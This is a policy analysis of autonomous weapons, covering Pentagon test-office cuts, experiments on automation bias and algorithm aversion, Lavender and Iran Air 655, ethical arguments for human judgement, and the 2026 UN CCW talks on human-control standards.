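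In April 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, proposed to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. Its budget document, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), requests $112.4 million for 2027, down from $336.1 million in 2026. The same proposal would raise total research, development and testing funds from $210.4 billion to $343.7 billion, so the office's share would fall from about 16 cents in every $100 to about 3 cents.

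Hegseth had already ordered the office's reorganisation in May 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that he considered some of the office's work redundant and thought it slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The Department of Defense's memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), gave officials seven days to end support from contractors' employees, but allowed the office to ask for some of it back after 60 days.

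According to the letter from Congress, the changes cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, while the programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173. The number of programmes per civilian post therefore rose from about two to almost six. This ratio is rough because it leaves out military staff and counts administrators, but the workload per person clearly grew.

GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff had more work than they could handle, sometimes in fields they did not know well, and lost access to test data for about two months. They told the auditors that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The letter presents this warning as GAO's own conclusion, which somewhat overstates its authority.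 The staff have an interest in keeping their office large, but they are also best placed to see what it now misses.

The office may not oversee some new kinds of weapon at all. As of February 2026, it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the "middle tier", a faster route for developing and buying weapons. Staff told GAO they worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid some tests. The faster route suits drones whose software changes every few weeks, but those frequent changes also mean the drones need repeated testing.

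The public can now see less of what the office finds. By the end of July 2026, all its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the Pentagon defends the cuts to the office as a way to save money. Keeping a weapon's exact weaknesses secret can protect it from an enemy, but the Pentagon had already cleared these reports for release.

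The Senate committee bill would meanwhile give the office the added duty of ensuring that autonomous weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries" and are robust enough to minimise failures. If Congress adopted both the bill and the budget request, the office would take on some of the Pentagon's hardest testing with a third of its 2026 budget.

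## Whether human judgement improves the outcome

A person who reviews a weapon's targets is meant to catch mistakes that testers missed, but two opposite tendencies can prevent this. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output without enough checking. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Researchers first measured these tendencies mostly in students and the general public, and more recently in soldiers and cadets.

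### Students, pilots and the public

An early experiment dealt with a planned version of the American Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, gave 64 engineering students a printed table of missiles and asked them to choose one for a target that had just appeared. Each student did this twice, once with symbols showing a computer's ranking of the missiles and once without. For half the students, the top-ranked missile was the wrong choice because they had intelligence that the program could not take into account.

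The symbols made the students much faster, accounting for about 37 percent of the variation in decision time once other factors are set aside. They did not make the students significantly more accurate overall, and the students made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right. The task may explain part of that gap, since students with the wrong ranking also had an extra fact to weigh. Cummings and Guerlain still left rankings out of their next prototype, which listed the missiles that could reach the target and let the operator choose.

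In a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, those with accurate computer advice did better than those without any, but those with wrong advice did worse. Whether advice helps therefore depends on how often it is right. Suppose a pilot makes the right decision 80 percent of the time alone, 90 percent with correct advice and 50 percent with wrong advice. The advice then helps overall only if it is correct more than 75 percent of the time.

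*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes a 1999 experiment in which 39 of 40 people followed incorrect automated instructions even though they could have checked them.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger test, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by wing and tail shape. In each of ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft. In most rounds, they could then change their answer after receiving advice that the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an AI. The advice was wrong about half the time.

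Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the predicted chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for people with a moderate amount and 16 percent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, though. Participants got just over half of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice from almost any source. People who know the job may behave differently. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine that found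 it used people paid to do small online jobs, who had little reason to check carefully.

### Soldiers and cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Using a statistical model, they estimated that when the AI was wrong and participants could see enough of the aircraft to check, cadets had an 8 percent chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 18 percent for the public.

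The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77 percent right in practice against 52 percent for the public. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so training in the use of AI may explain less of the gap than it seems to. The cadets switched more often when their adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of rounds) than when testing was still under way (4.6 percent). It made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI.

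Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion a far bigger problem than automation bias. This figure is probably much too high. The cadets played 1,180 easy rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. Cadets in those rounds were already right and had no reason to change their answer.

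Better evidence of aversion comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky apparently describes the same study in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). He writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but that the gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. He does not say how large the gap was.

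This distrust of software counts against the common assumption that soldiers simply defer to computers. But distrusting software more than a colleague improves decisions only if the software is less reliable than the colleague, and the details that closed the gap in trust are useful only if they help people spot errors. Participants in an experiment also know that someone is studying their answers, unlike an analyst in the tenth hour of a shift.

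In an Australian experiment, AI advice made no detectable difference. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, asked 81 trainee officers to operate a simulated gun protecting a patrol. Each officer watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with, for example, a rifle or a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct AI labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The officers seem to have relied on what they could see for themselves. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, therefore limit the finding to fairly simple scenes. A drone operator who sees only a blurred shape in a green box has much less information than these officers had.

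Moral advice had a larger effect. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human as their adviser. They then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The overall shift was large (an effect size of 0.58 on a scale where 1 is the maximum). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

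Cadets changed 49 percent of answers after advice from the robot and 48 percent after advice from the human. No group answered again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they had a second chance. Even so, the result suggests that replacing a machine adviser with a human one would not make a commander's judgement more independent.

### Machine-made target lists in Gaza

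None of these experiments reproduced the work of reviewing thousands of targets during a war. The best-known real case is Lavender, an Israeli program that searched intelligence data for suspected fighters in Gaza. According to reports cited in Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), some soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000.

The Israeli military rejected these reports when they appeared in April 2024. It denied using AI to identify people as fighters, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, also think the early accounts of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the results to how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. The early accounts came from anonymous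 soldiers, and the military has an interest in denying them. Logs of review times could resolve the dispute over how long analysts spent on each target, but Israel has not published any.

At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At ten minutes each, the work would take about 6,200 hours, which 30 analysts could finish in the same five weeks. Hasty review of a long list is therefore avoidable. If reviews did take only 20 seconds, commanders had either chosen speed or assigned too few reviewers.

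The explanation that Kahn and colleagues favour would be no more reassuring. If commanders accept a list of 37,000 names on which 10 percent are wrong, 3,700 people are listed by mistake, and reviewers who catch half of the errors still leave 1,850 of them on the list. Commanders could protect more of these people by requiring stronger evidence before adding a name, however carefully the reviewers work.

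Reviewers also can't assess options the software never shows them. War on the Rocks (2026) explains that in ordinary automation bias, a commander can see several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the recommended one. Software that filters the options first can remove some before the commander knows they exist. A commander who sees only a list of ten suspected fighters, for example, can't tell from it that an ammunition depot with nobody near it would have been a better target.

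Even perfect review would not limit total destruction. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with a system that produces 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Armies have often held back because they lacked targets or the means to strike them all, and software removes part of that restraint. He presents this as a theoretical argument. One remedy he suggests is a fixed ceiling on civilian harm in strikes that software helped to plan. This would limit the harm from each strike but not the number of strikes, which would need a separate limit.

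### Iran Air 655

People can also make the wrong decision when a machine has given them correct information. The crew of the USS Vincennes had correct data about the Iranian airliner they shot down in 1988. Kahn and colleagues, who treat the case as algorithm aversion, write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

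Cummings blames the display for the controllers' belief that the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. The display did not show the airliner's rate of change in altitude, so they had to compare readings taken at different times and subtract them during combat. According to Cummings, investigators found nothing wrong with the hardware or software. Her explanation is more convincing than a general distrust of computers, because it identifies how the crew could misread correct data. As a remedy, adding an arrow to show that an aircraft is climbing would also be easier than changing how people behave under stress.

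On the Vincennes, a human mistake was enough to start an attack. For some targets, it is safer to fire only if the software and a person independently judge the target hostile. If each would mistake an airliner for an attacker once in 100 times, and their mistakes are unrelated, both would make that mistake once in 10,000 times. But if they rely on the same faulty reading, as people did in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the rate could stay close to one in 100.

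This protection also means missing more real attackers. If the software and the person each recognise 95 percent of them, and their errors are independent, they will agree on only about 90 percent. An army hunting trucks behind the front can usually accept the extra misses, but a warship under missile attack may be unable to.

### The argument from legal judgement

Some arguments for a human decision would survive even if machines became more accurate than people. One is based on the law of armed conflict:

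1. The rule of proportionality requires attackers to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.
2. Only a person can weigh such different things in a particular situation.
3. When a weapon chooses its own target after launch, no person has made that judgement about the attack.
4. The attack is therefore unlawful.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives a soldier's case for the second premise. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use behaviour and context to work out which. Ramos thinks software only compares patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but doesn't think they would work in close combat on the ground.

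People get this wrong too, as Ramos did in Afghanistan in 2009. His snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted enemy radio all seemed to confirm a target, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two American soldiers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, as long as a person still made the decision.

The strongest objection is to the third premise. A commander can make the legal judgement before launch, as armies already do when they fire a cruise missile at a target hundreds of kilometres away. Someone who sends a drone to a closed road for 20 minutes can weigh the likely harm to civilians without knowing which truck it will hit.

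This objection holds only if the facts behind the judgement are still true when the drone strikes, so it supports only permissions that strictly limit the target, place and time.

### The argument from responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). In outline, it runs:

1. An army may fight only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for wrongful deaths.
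2. It is fair to blame someone only for what they could control or foresee.
3. The designers of a weapon that learns can't foresee everything it will do, the commander doesn't choose its targets, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
4. Nobody would then be responsible for the wrongful deaths it caused, so armies should not use it.

This is known as the *responsibility gap*. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) makes a similar argument and adds that accountability has long deterred people from doing harm. If nobody expects to answer for a mistake, fewer people will work to prevent it.

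One reply to Sparrow is that the commander is still responsible for launching the weapon. Suppose a commander knows that a drone mistakes one civilian truck in 100 for an army truck and sends it to a busy road anyway. The commander didn't choose which driver would die, but knowingly accepted the risk that one would. Sparrow's argument is much stronger when the weapon does something that neither its testers nor its commander could reasonably have expected.

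Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that a commander may be responsible in principle and still escape punishment. International criminal law requires intent, and if a drone was jammed in flight, it may be impossible to establish what it detected. He asks who intended the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, since the operators had selected a category of target and not a victim. The example fits his argument badly, because people chose to send the drone to a petrol station in a city. But he is right that a prosecutor would struggle to prosecute an honest and unforeseeable error. He wants binding duties for states that use unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them.

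Requiring a human decision would not guarantee accountability either. The United States court-martialled nobody over Iran Air 655, although people had made every important decision. Investigators can question whoever approved an attack, but accountability also depends on the military's willingness to act on what they find.

### Blame for failures that operators could not prevent

A required approval can also misplace responsibility, because the operator may take the blame for a failure and so protect the system and its designers. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

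The Cove describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to judge an AI system's target recommendations and must answer for them. The commander did not build or review the system and cannot fully audit it. If a recommendation is wrong in a way that nobody could have discovered in that time, blaming the commander only nominally closes Sparrow's responsibility gap.

Cummings worries about the reverse, that operators will feel too little responsibility. She argues that a computer screen can act as a *moral buffer*, which lets people distance themselves from what they do. She cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which participants believed they were giving someone electric shocks. About 70 percent refused when they could see the other person, but only 35 percent refused when the person was out of sight.

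Making people explain their decisions seems to help. In an experiment from 2000 that Cummings describes, participants in a flight simulation who had to justify their performance showed less automation bias and did better overall. But they had a real chance to notice the errors, and accountability can't help an operator spot a civilian who does not appear on the screen.

Blame would be fairer if it matched what each person could change. The operator should answer for ignoring a bus in plain view, the commander for giving that operator 200 targets an hour, and the manufacturer for hiding a known fault. Investigators can tell these failures apart only if the system records what the operator saw and for how long.

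Cummings also recommends involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people tend to try less hard in a group. This advice conflicts with adding a second reviewer to catch mistakes, since two reviewers who each assume the other has checked may do worse than one who knows nobody else will check.

### The argument from dignity

According to the argument from dignity, killing by machine wrongs the victim however accurate the machine is. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, raised this concern in a 2013 report. One version runs:

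1. Killing someone can be acceptable only if whoever decides on it recognises the victim as a person and has a reason to kill them.
2. Software matches sensor data to a profile and does not recognise anyone as a person.
3. When software chooses the victim, nobody has made the decision that respect for a person requires.
4. The killing is therefore wrong, even if the victim was a lawful target.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge and need not shoot first to protect themselves. If people wrongly killed ten civilians in 1,000 attacks and machines wrongly killed five, requiring human decisions would lead to five more wrongful deaths, which would be hard to defend as a way of respecting the dead.

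Some evidence supports Arkin's view of soldiers. According to a reader's summary of the *Black Box Warfare* results in the comments at Schneier on Security, participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. But a machine that feels no anger will still carry out orders that a commander gives in anger, and nobody has yet shown that autonomous weapons make fewer wrongful attacks on the ground than soldiers with similar equipment. Arkin has supported a moratorium on such weapons until they can meet a high standard.

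The dignity argument also seems to apply to much of ordinary warfare, since an artillery crew firing at map coordinates may never see the people they kill. Defenders of the argument can reply that a person at least decided to fire at that place, but a commander who sends a drone to a particular stretch of road has made a similar decision. To condemn only the drone, they must explain why it matters so much that software selects which of the people there to attack.

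The disagreement is over whether the way someone is killed can matter enough to outweigh a lower risk of wrongful death. Someone who thinks it can might still reject autonomous weapons that outperform soldiers. For Arkin, a large enough improvement in accuracy would justify using them.

### Which arguments call for approval of each strike

The arguments support different arrangements, and none of them is satisfied by a person pressing a button without understanding the attack.

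| Argument | Approval of each strike | Supervision with a veto | Advance authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer mistakes | Helps if the person has information the software lacks | Helps if there is also time to use it | Acceptable if tests show fewer wrongful attacks than under human approval |
| Legal judgement | Satisfied if the person can assess the surroundings | Satisfied if someone has judged the likely harm, before or during the attack | Satisfied if the limits keep that judgement valid |
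| Responsibility | Satisfied if the person had a real chance to refuse | Falls mainly on whoever switched on automatic fire, if the supervisor has seconds | Satisfied if the commander could foresee the weapon's behaviour |
| Dignity | Satisfied only if the person considers the people who may die | Not satisfied if the software chooses the victims | Not satisfied if the software chooses the victims |

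Only the dignity argument implies that a human must decide on each strike as a matter of principle. The other arguments imply this when conditions change too quickly for an earlier decision to remain sound, such as on a road that civilians use.

ARI argues that realistic combat conditions turn supervision into rubber-stamping. The West Point cadets resisted most of the wrong advice they could check, so the experiments don't show that this always happens. They do suggest that an operator needs a clear view and a way to check the software's answer in order to be useful. If an army can't provide both, requiring approval adds little accuracy and still exposes the operator to blame.

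The dignity argument hardly applies to a target with nobody aboard, such as a Shahed drone, but it applies fully to a truck with a driver. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would only partly address it, because an autonomous weapon could still attack a tank and kill the crew without any person having decided on their deaths.

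## What law and policy require of the human role

No treaty sets out what a person must do before an autonomous weapon attacks. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to protect civilians, but it has no rules on approvals, vetoes or time limits. Governments have spent more than ten years looking for words to describe the human role, and three phrases have gained serious support: "meaningful human control", "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

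### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group used "meaningful" to exclude an operator who presses a fire button whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding the attack.

Two years later, the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre divided the idea into three parts. The operator must make an informed and conscious decision to use the weapon. The operator must also know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. Testing and training must be good enough to make control effective. By the British account, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 consciously decided to fire, but they would fail this test because they lacked a full picture of the airspace and the Army had trained them poorly.

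"Meaningful human control" has no agreed legal definition, and its supporters want different things. Someone persuaded by the argument from dignity would demand a human decision about every person killed. The ICRC repeated its call for such control in November 2026, according to Jurist, yet it accepts weapons that choose among tanks and warships by themselves within strict limits. The phrase is useful to a campaign because both can endorse it, but a court would struggle to apply it.

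### The American alternative

Since 2012, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has required weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The 2023 version kept this standard. A person may exercise that judgement well before the attack. For example, a commander can use judgement in deciding to send a drone to a closed road for 20 minutes, even without being able to control it afterwards.

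American diplomats defend this flexibility with three arguments, according to the Lieber Institute. They argue that no single threshold suits every weapon, since a gun defending a base against drones may need less human input than a loitering munition over a city. They also argue that existing law already demands human judgement, and that fixed standards would hold back armies whose enemies ignore them. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

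The first argument works against a rule that gives every operator the same number of seconds, but not against one whose demands vary with the danger to civilians. The argument about enemies is strongest for defence against missiles and weakest for attacks that can wait.

American officials also worry that talk of controlling machines obscures the responsibility of the people who use them. But requiring a commander to keep a weapon under control doesn't remove the commander's responsibility for launching it.

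The Lieber Institute writes that the American standard means people must be able to understand, intervene in and override a weapon "when necessary". This reading is stricter than the directive's definitions, which treat operator-supervised weapons as only one kind of autonomous weapon and so allow for weapons that nobody can override. The institute is more convincing when it warns that the standard could become a formality unless the Pentagon adds safeguards, such as minimum procedures for reviewing targets.

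### The phrase from Geneva

The UN talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. It has 128 parties. A group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from 2024 to 2026 on a draft called the rolling text.

The November 2024 version of the draft treated human control and judgement as essential, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The chair later wrote a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. In September 2025, delegates were still debating what the phrase meant. Even so, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching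 Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025).

The wording is a compromise between the American position that the human role varies with the situation ("context-appropriate") and the campaigners' main demand ("control"). The Lieber Institute writes that more than 70 states supported either this phrase or "meaningful human control" in March 2026.

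The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS also listed measures that make the phrase more specific. Under the draft, states should keep each weapon under a responsible chain of command and have a human assess the legal duties. They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly, for example by learning during flight, without human intervention. These are largely the limits a careful commander would set under advance authorisation, so the draft treats decisions made before launch as a form of human control.

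### Meaningful human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that "control" is the wrong word for working with capable machines, because it implies that the machines have little autonomy and that people micromanage them.

Australian military doctrine distinguishes command from control. Command includes responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is narrower and mainly concerns how subordinates carry out orders. Many Western armies practise *mission command*, in which a leader explains the purpose of an operation, sets the acceptable risk and describes the desired result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. The practice goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army.

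Under meaningful human command, machines would have freedom to act within a commander's purpose, much as a lieutenant does. For example, a commander might tell a lieutenant to stop supplies reaching a town by evening without endangering its residents. The lieutenant can choose between blocking a bridge and ambushing trucks, and can call off the ambush if refugees appear on the road.

The comparison with a lieutenant is also the idea's weakness. Mission command depends on trust and a shared understanding of the purpose. A drone that matches trucks to a target profile doesn't understand why the commander wants them stopped, and it can't recognise that refugees have changed the situation unless someone has designed it to. Hepworth and colleagues partly accept this, answering "yes and no" to whether machines can follow several principles of mission command.

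Their criticism of "control" is also too broad. Horowitz and Scharre's version requires an informed decision and an effective weapon, but not that anyone steer the weapon, so limits set before launch could meet it.

### What each standard permits

| Standard | Per-strike approval | Supervision with a veto | Advance authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Permitted if the person has enough information and time | Left open; depends on whether the supervisor could really stop the attack | Left open; supporters disagree |
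| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Permitted | Permitted; the time a supervisor needs is left open | Permitted, usually after senior review; how strict the limits must be is left open |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control (December 2025 draft) | Permitted | Permitted; the time a supervisor needs is left open | Permitted with limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks; their size is left open |
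| Meaningful human command | Permitted, but too restrictive as a general rule | Permitted | Permitted; closest to the idea |

None of the standards clearly forbids any of the three arrangements, so a government can support a standard without giving up a type of weapon. The practical differences are in the conditions the standards set. The December draft could allow a permission to attack two army trucks on one road within 20 minutes, but it would rule out a permission to attack "everything" in an area, as the drone engineer Kokhanovskyy described, because that sets no limit on the type of target.

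### The text of 4 September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus. The official date is Friday 4 September because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that all 128 parties had agreed. Consensus means that nobody blocked the report, which does not imply that every government endorsed every paragraph. The report is not a treaty and creates no new legal duties.

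It first describes the weapons it covers. A lethal autonomous weapon system combines weapons and other technology "operating together" and can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without human intervention. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, examines what this wording leaves unsettled. The December draft had required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it.

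The looser wording might cover a distant sensor or a program that proposes targets, if either can contribute to an autonomous attack. Sari points out that states might then have to review such equipment as part of a weapon. Such reviews could be useful, because software that narrows a target list can affect an attack more than the drone that carries it out. But the parts of a military network may combine differently in each attack, so lawyers could struggle to decide in advance what to review.

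Before the adoption, the chair also recorded the understanding that a system should be judged by what it can do, whatever purpose its designers had, according to a United Nations transcript. A drone that can choose its own targets therefore counts as autonomous even if its unit always uses it with approval.

The second understanding defines a "specific group of targets" as one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a class of targets and it selects among them, the weapon is still autonomous. This closely follows the American distinction between a selected convoy and any truck of a certain type. It also suggests that a drone that can only follow a truck marked by an operator falls outside the text, however far away the truck was when marked.

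For the weapons it does cover, the report affirms that the law of armed conflict applies and restricts weapons that cannot comply with it. It also calls for control and human judgement, legal reviews, measures to reduce risks, and human accountability. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that In den Bosch presented these elements to a preparatory meeting the following week. At that meeting, Italy's delegate said people could exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", which could include decisions made before launch.

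Several passages changed on the way from the December draft:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", as the American and Turkish delegations quote it |
| Stages covered | Design, development and use | No reference to design and development |
| Ethics | Commanders should have due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
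| Understanding the weapon | States should ensure that people understand its abilities and limits | It must be possible to understand its use and expected effects |
| Unlawful weapons | States should not make, stockpile or transfer them | Paragraph deleted |
| Modified weapons | States should review important changes | Left for later talks |

The new word order avoids the term "human control", which the United States had refused in March. In "control and human judgment", "human" describes only the judgement, so a government could argue that a timer or a boundary stored in the drone provides the control, as long as a person judged the attack beforehand.

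The revised draft's change from understanding a weapon to being *able* to understand it is more important. When the chair introduced the draft on 3 September, he explained that it is difficult to ensure that people understand something (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). An army can test its commanders on what a drone does in snow, even if nobody can guarantee that they understand it. The weaker wording seems to allow a commander to launch a drone without having read its test results, provided the results were clear enough to read.

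The chair deleted the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons because states could not agree whether to use "shall" or "should". Some rejected "shall" as treaty language, but "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to cover the risk of weapons passing into the wrong hands.

Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. It also objects to the loss of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The December draft didn't contain these words, so states added them in 2026 and then removed them. According to the ICRC, the July version required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. Without that requirement, testers have much less to measure.

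The December draft would have confined these weapons to military objects within a defined perimeter, but this restriction had also disappeared by July. The ICRC asked states to restore a similar limit and to add its proposed ban on weapons that target people.

France and the United States said in September that states still had to work out when and how to review modifications to weapons. The question matters most for drones whose software changes every few weeks. Until states settle it, an army could review a drone once and then send it into battle with recognition software that its lawyers have never examined. French diplomats also wanted more work on how far a weapon may change its own mission limits. The chair had tried to make the wording on that subject more precise by using the word "material".

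### Two more years of talks

The report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November. The parties gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Jurist reports that they will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

About 100 countries had wanted to go further and adopt binding rules on a short timetable, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International. Stop Killer Robots' announcement, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, gives a similar number. Jurist describes those 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a broader group than the headline suggests.

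In September Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, already about 55 percent of all parties. But the convention works by consensus, so one determined opponent can block negotiations, however large the majority in favour.

**The United States** favoured voluntary norms. In September its delegation had asked for a mandate lasting several years, with more meetings and smaller groups of legal and technical specialists. It also wanted states to share how they apply existing law to these weapons, so that the talks could keep up with practice. The request has some merit, since the experts had only 30 days of formal meetings in three years and ran out of time on modified weapons. But more meetings would not settle whether the result should be binding.

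**Russia** raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. Its delegate said in September that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that such weapons could reduce the harm of war. He accepted that human control is important for obeying the law but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. On that view, Russia could say a drone was under human control because a person chose the petrol station it flew towards.

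Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. They and their supporters argue that governments did not design the existing laws of war for targeting decisions made by machines. Austria also fears that countries will interpret those laws differently. It warned in September that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. Panama suggested limiting any repeat of the old mandate to five days of meetings, partly because the disarmament calendar was already full.

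The ICRC regretted that the conference did not agree on a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate binding rules. It had argued in August that the draft elements were a strong enough basis to start negotiations, even without the additions it had proposed.

The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". That description is fair, because the group's new task is to write an instrument, whereas its earlier task was to write elements that might go into one. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The delay matters because armies already use drones that choose their own targets, and will have bought many more of them by the end of 2028.

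### Where China and Turkey stand

China said in September that it supported the continuous development of rules within the convention and wanted the next mandate to be acceptable to everyone. This commits China to little, though it sounds more favourable to regulation than the Russian position. Hepworth and colleagues note that China backed a ban in 2018, but on criteria they consider implausible. To be banned, a weapon had to meet several conditions, including being impossible to stop once activated. A drone with a timer that ends its search would escape such a ban, even if it chose every target itself.

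Turkey joined the September consensus but attached a statement saying that the text creates no new legal duties and that each "must" in it applies only as far as a state's existing obligations go. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty whose Article 36 requires states to review new weapons, so it does not accept that rule as binding.

Turkey's statement also explicitly defends advance authorisation. Turkey does not read the text as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It accepts autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised beforehand, including for navigation and self-protection. Nobody in the transcript objected, though silence late in a negotiation is weak evidence that other states agree.

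Turkey also insisted that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Supporters of a binding protocol would therefore have to overcome opposition from Turkey as well as from the larger powers.

### How the Pentagon reviews a weapon

While the talks continue, national rules have the most practical effect. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons twice.

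The first review comes before formal development. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the project. They check whether the design allows appropriate human judgement and whether the weapon can finish its attack within the intended time and area. They also look at protection against failures and tampering, the plans for testing, and a preliminary legal review.

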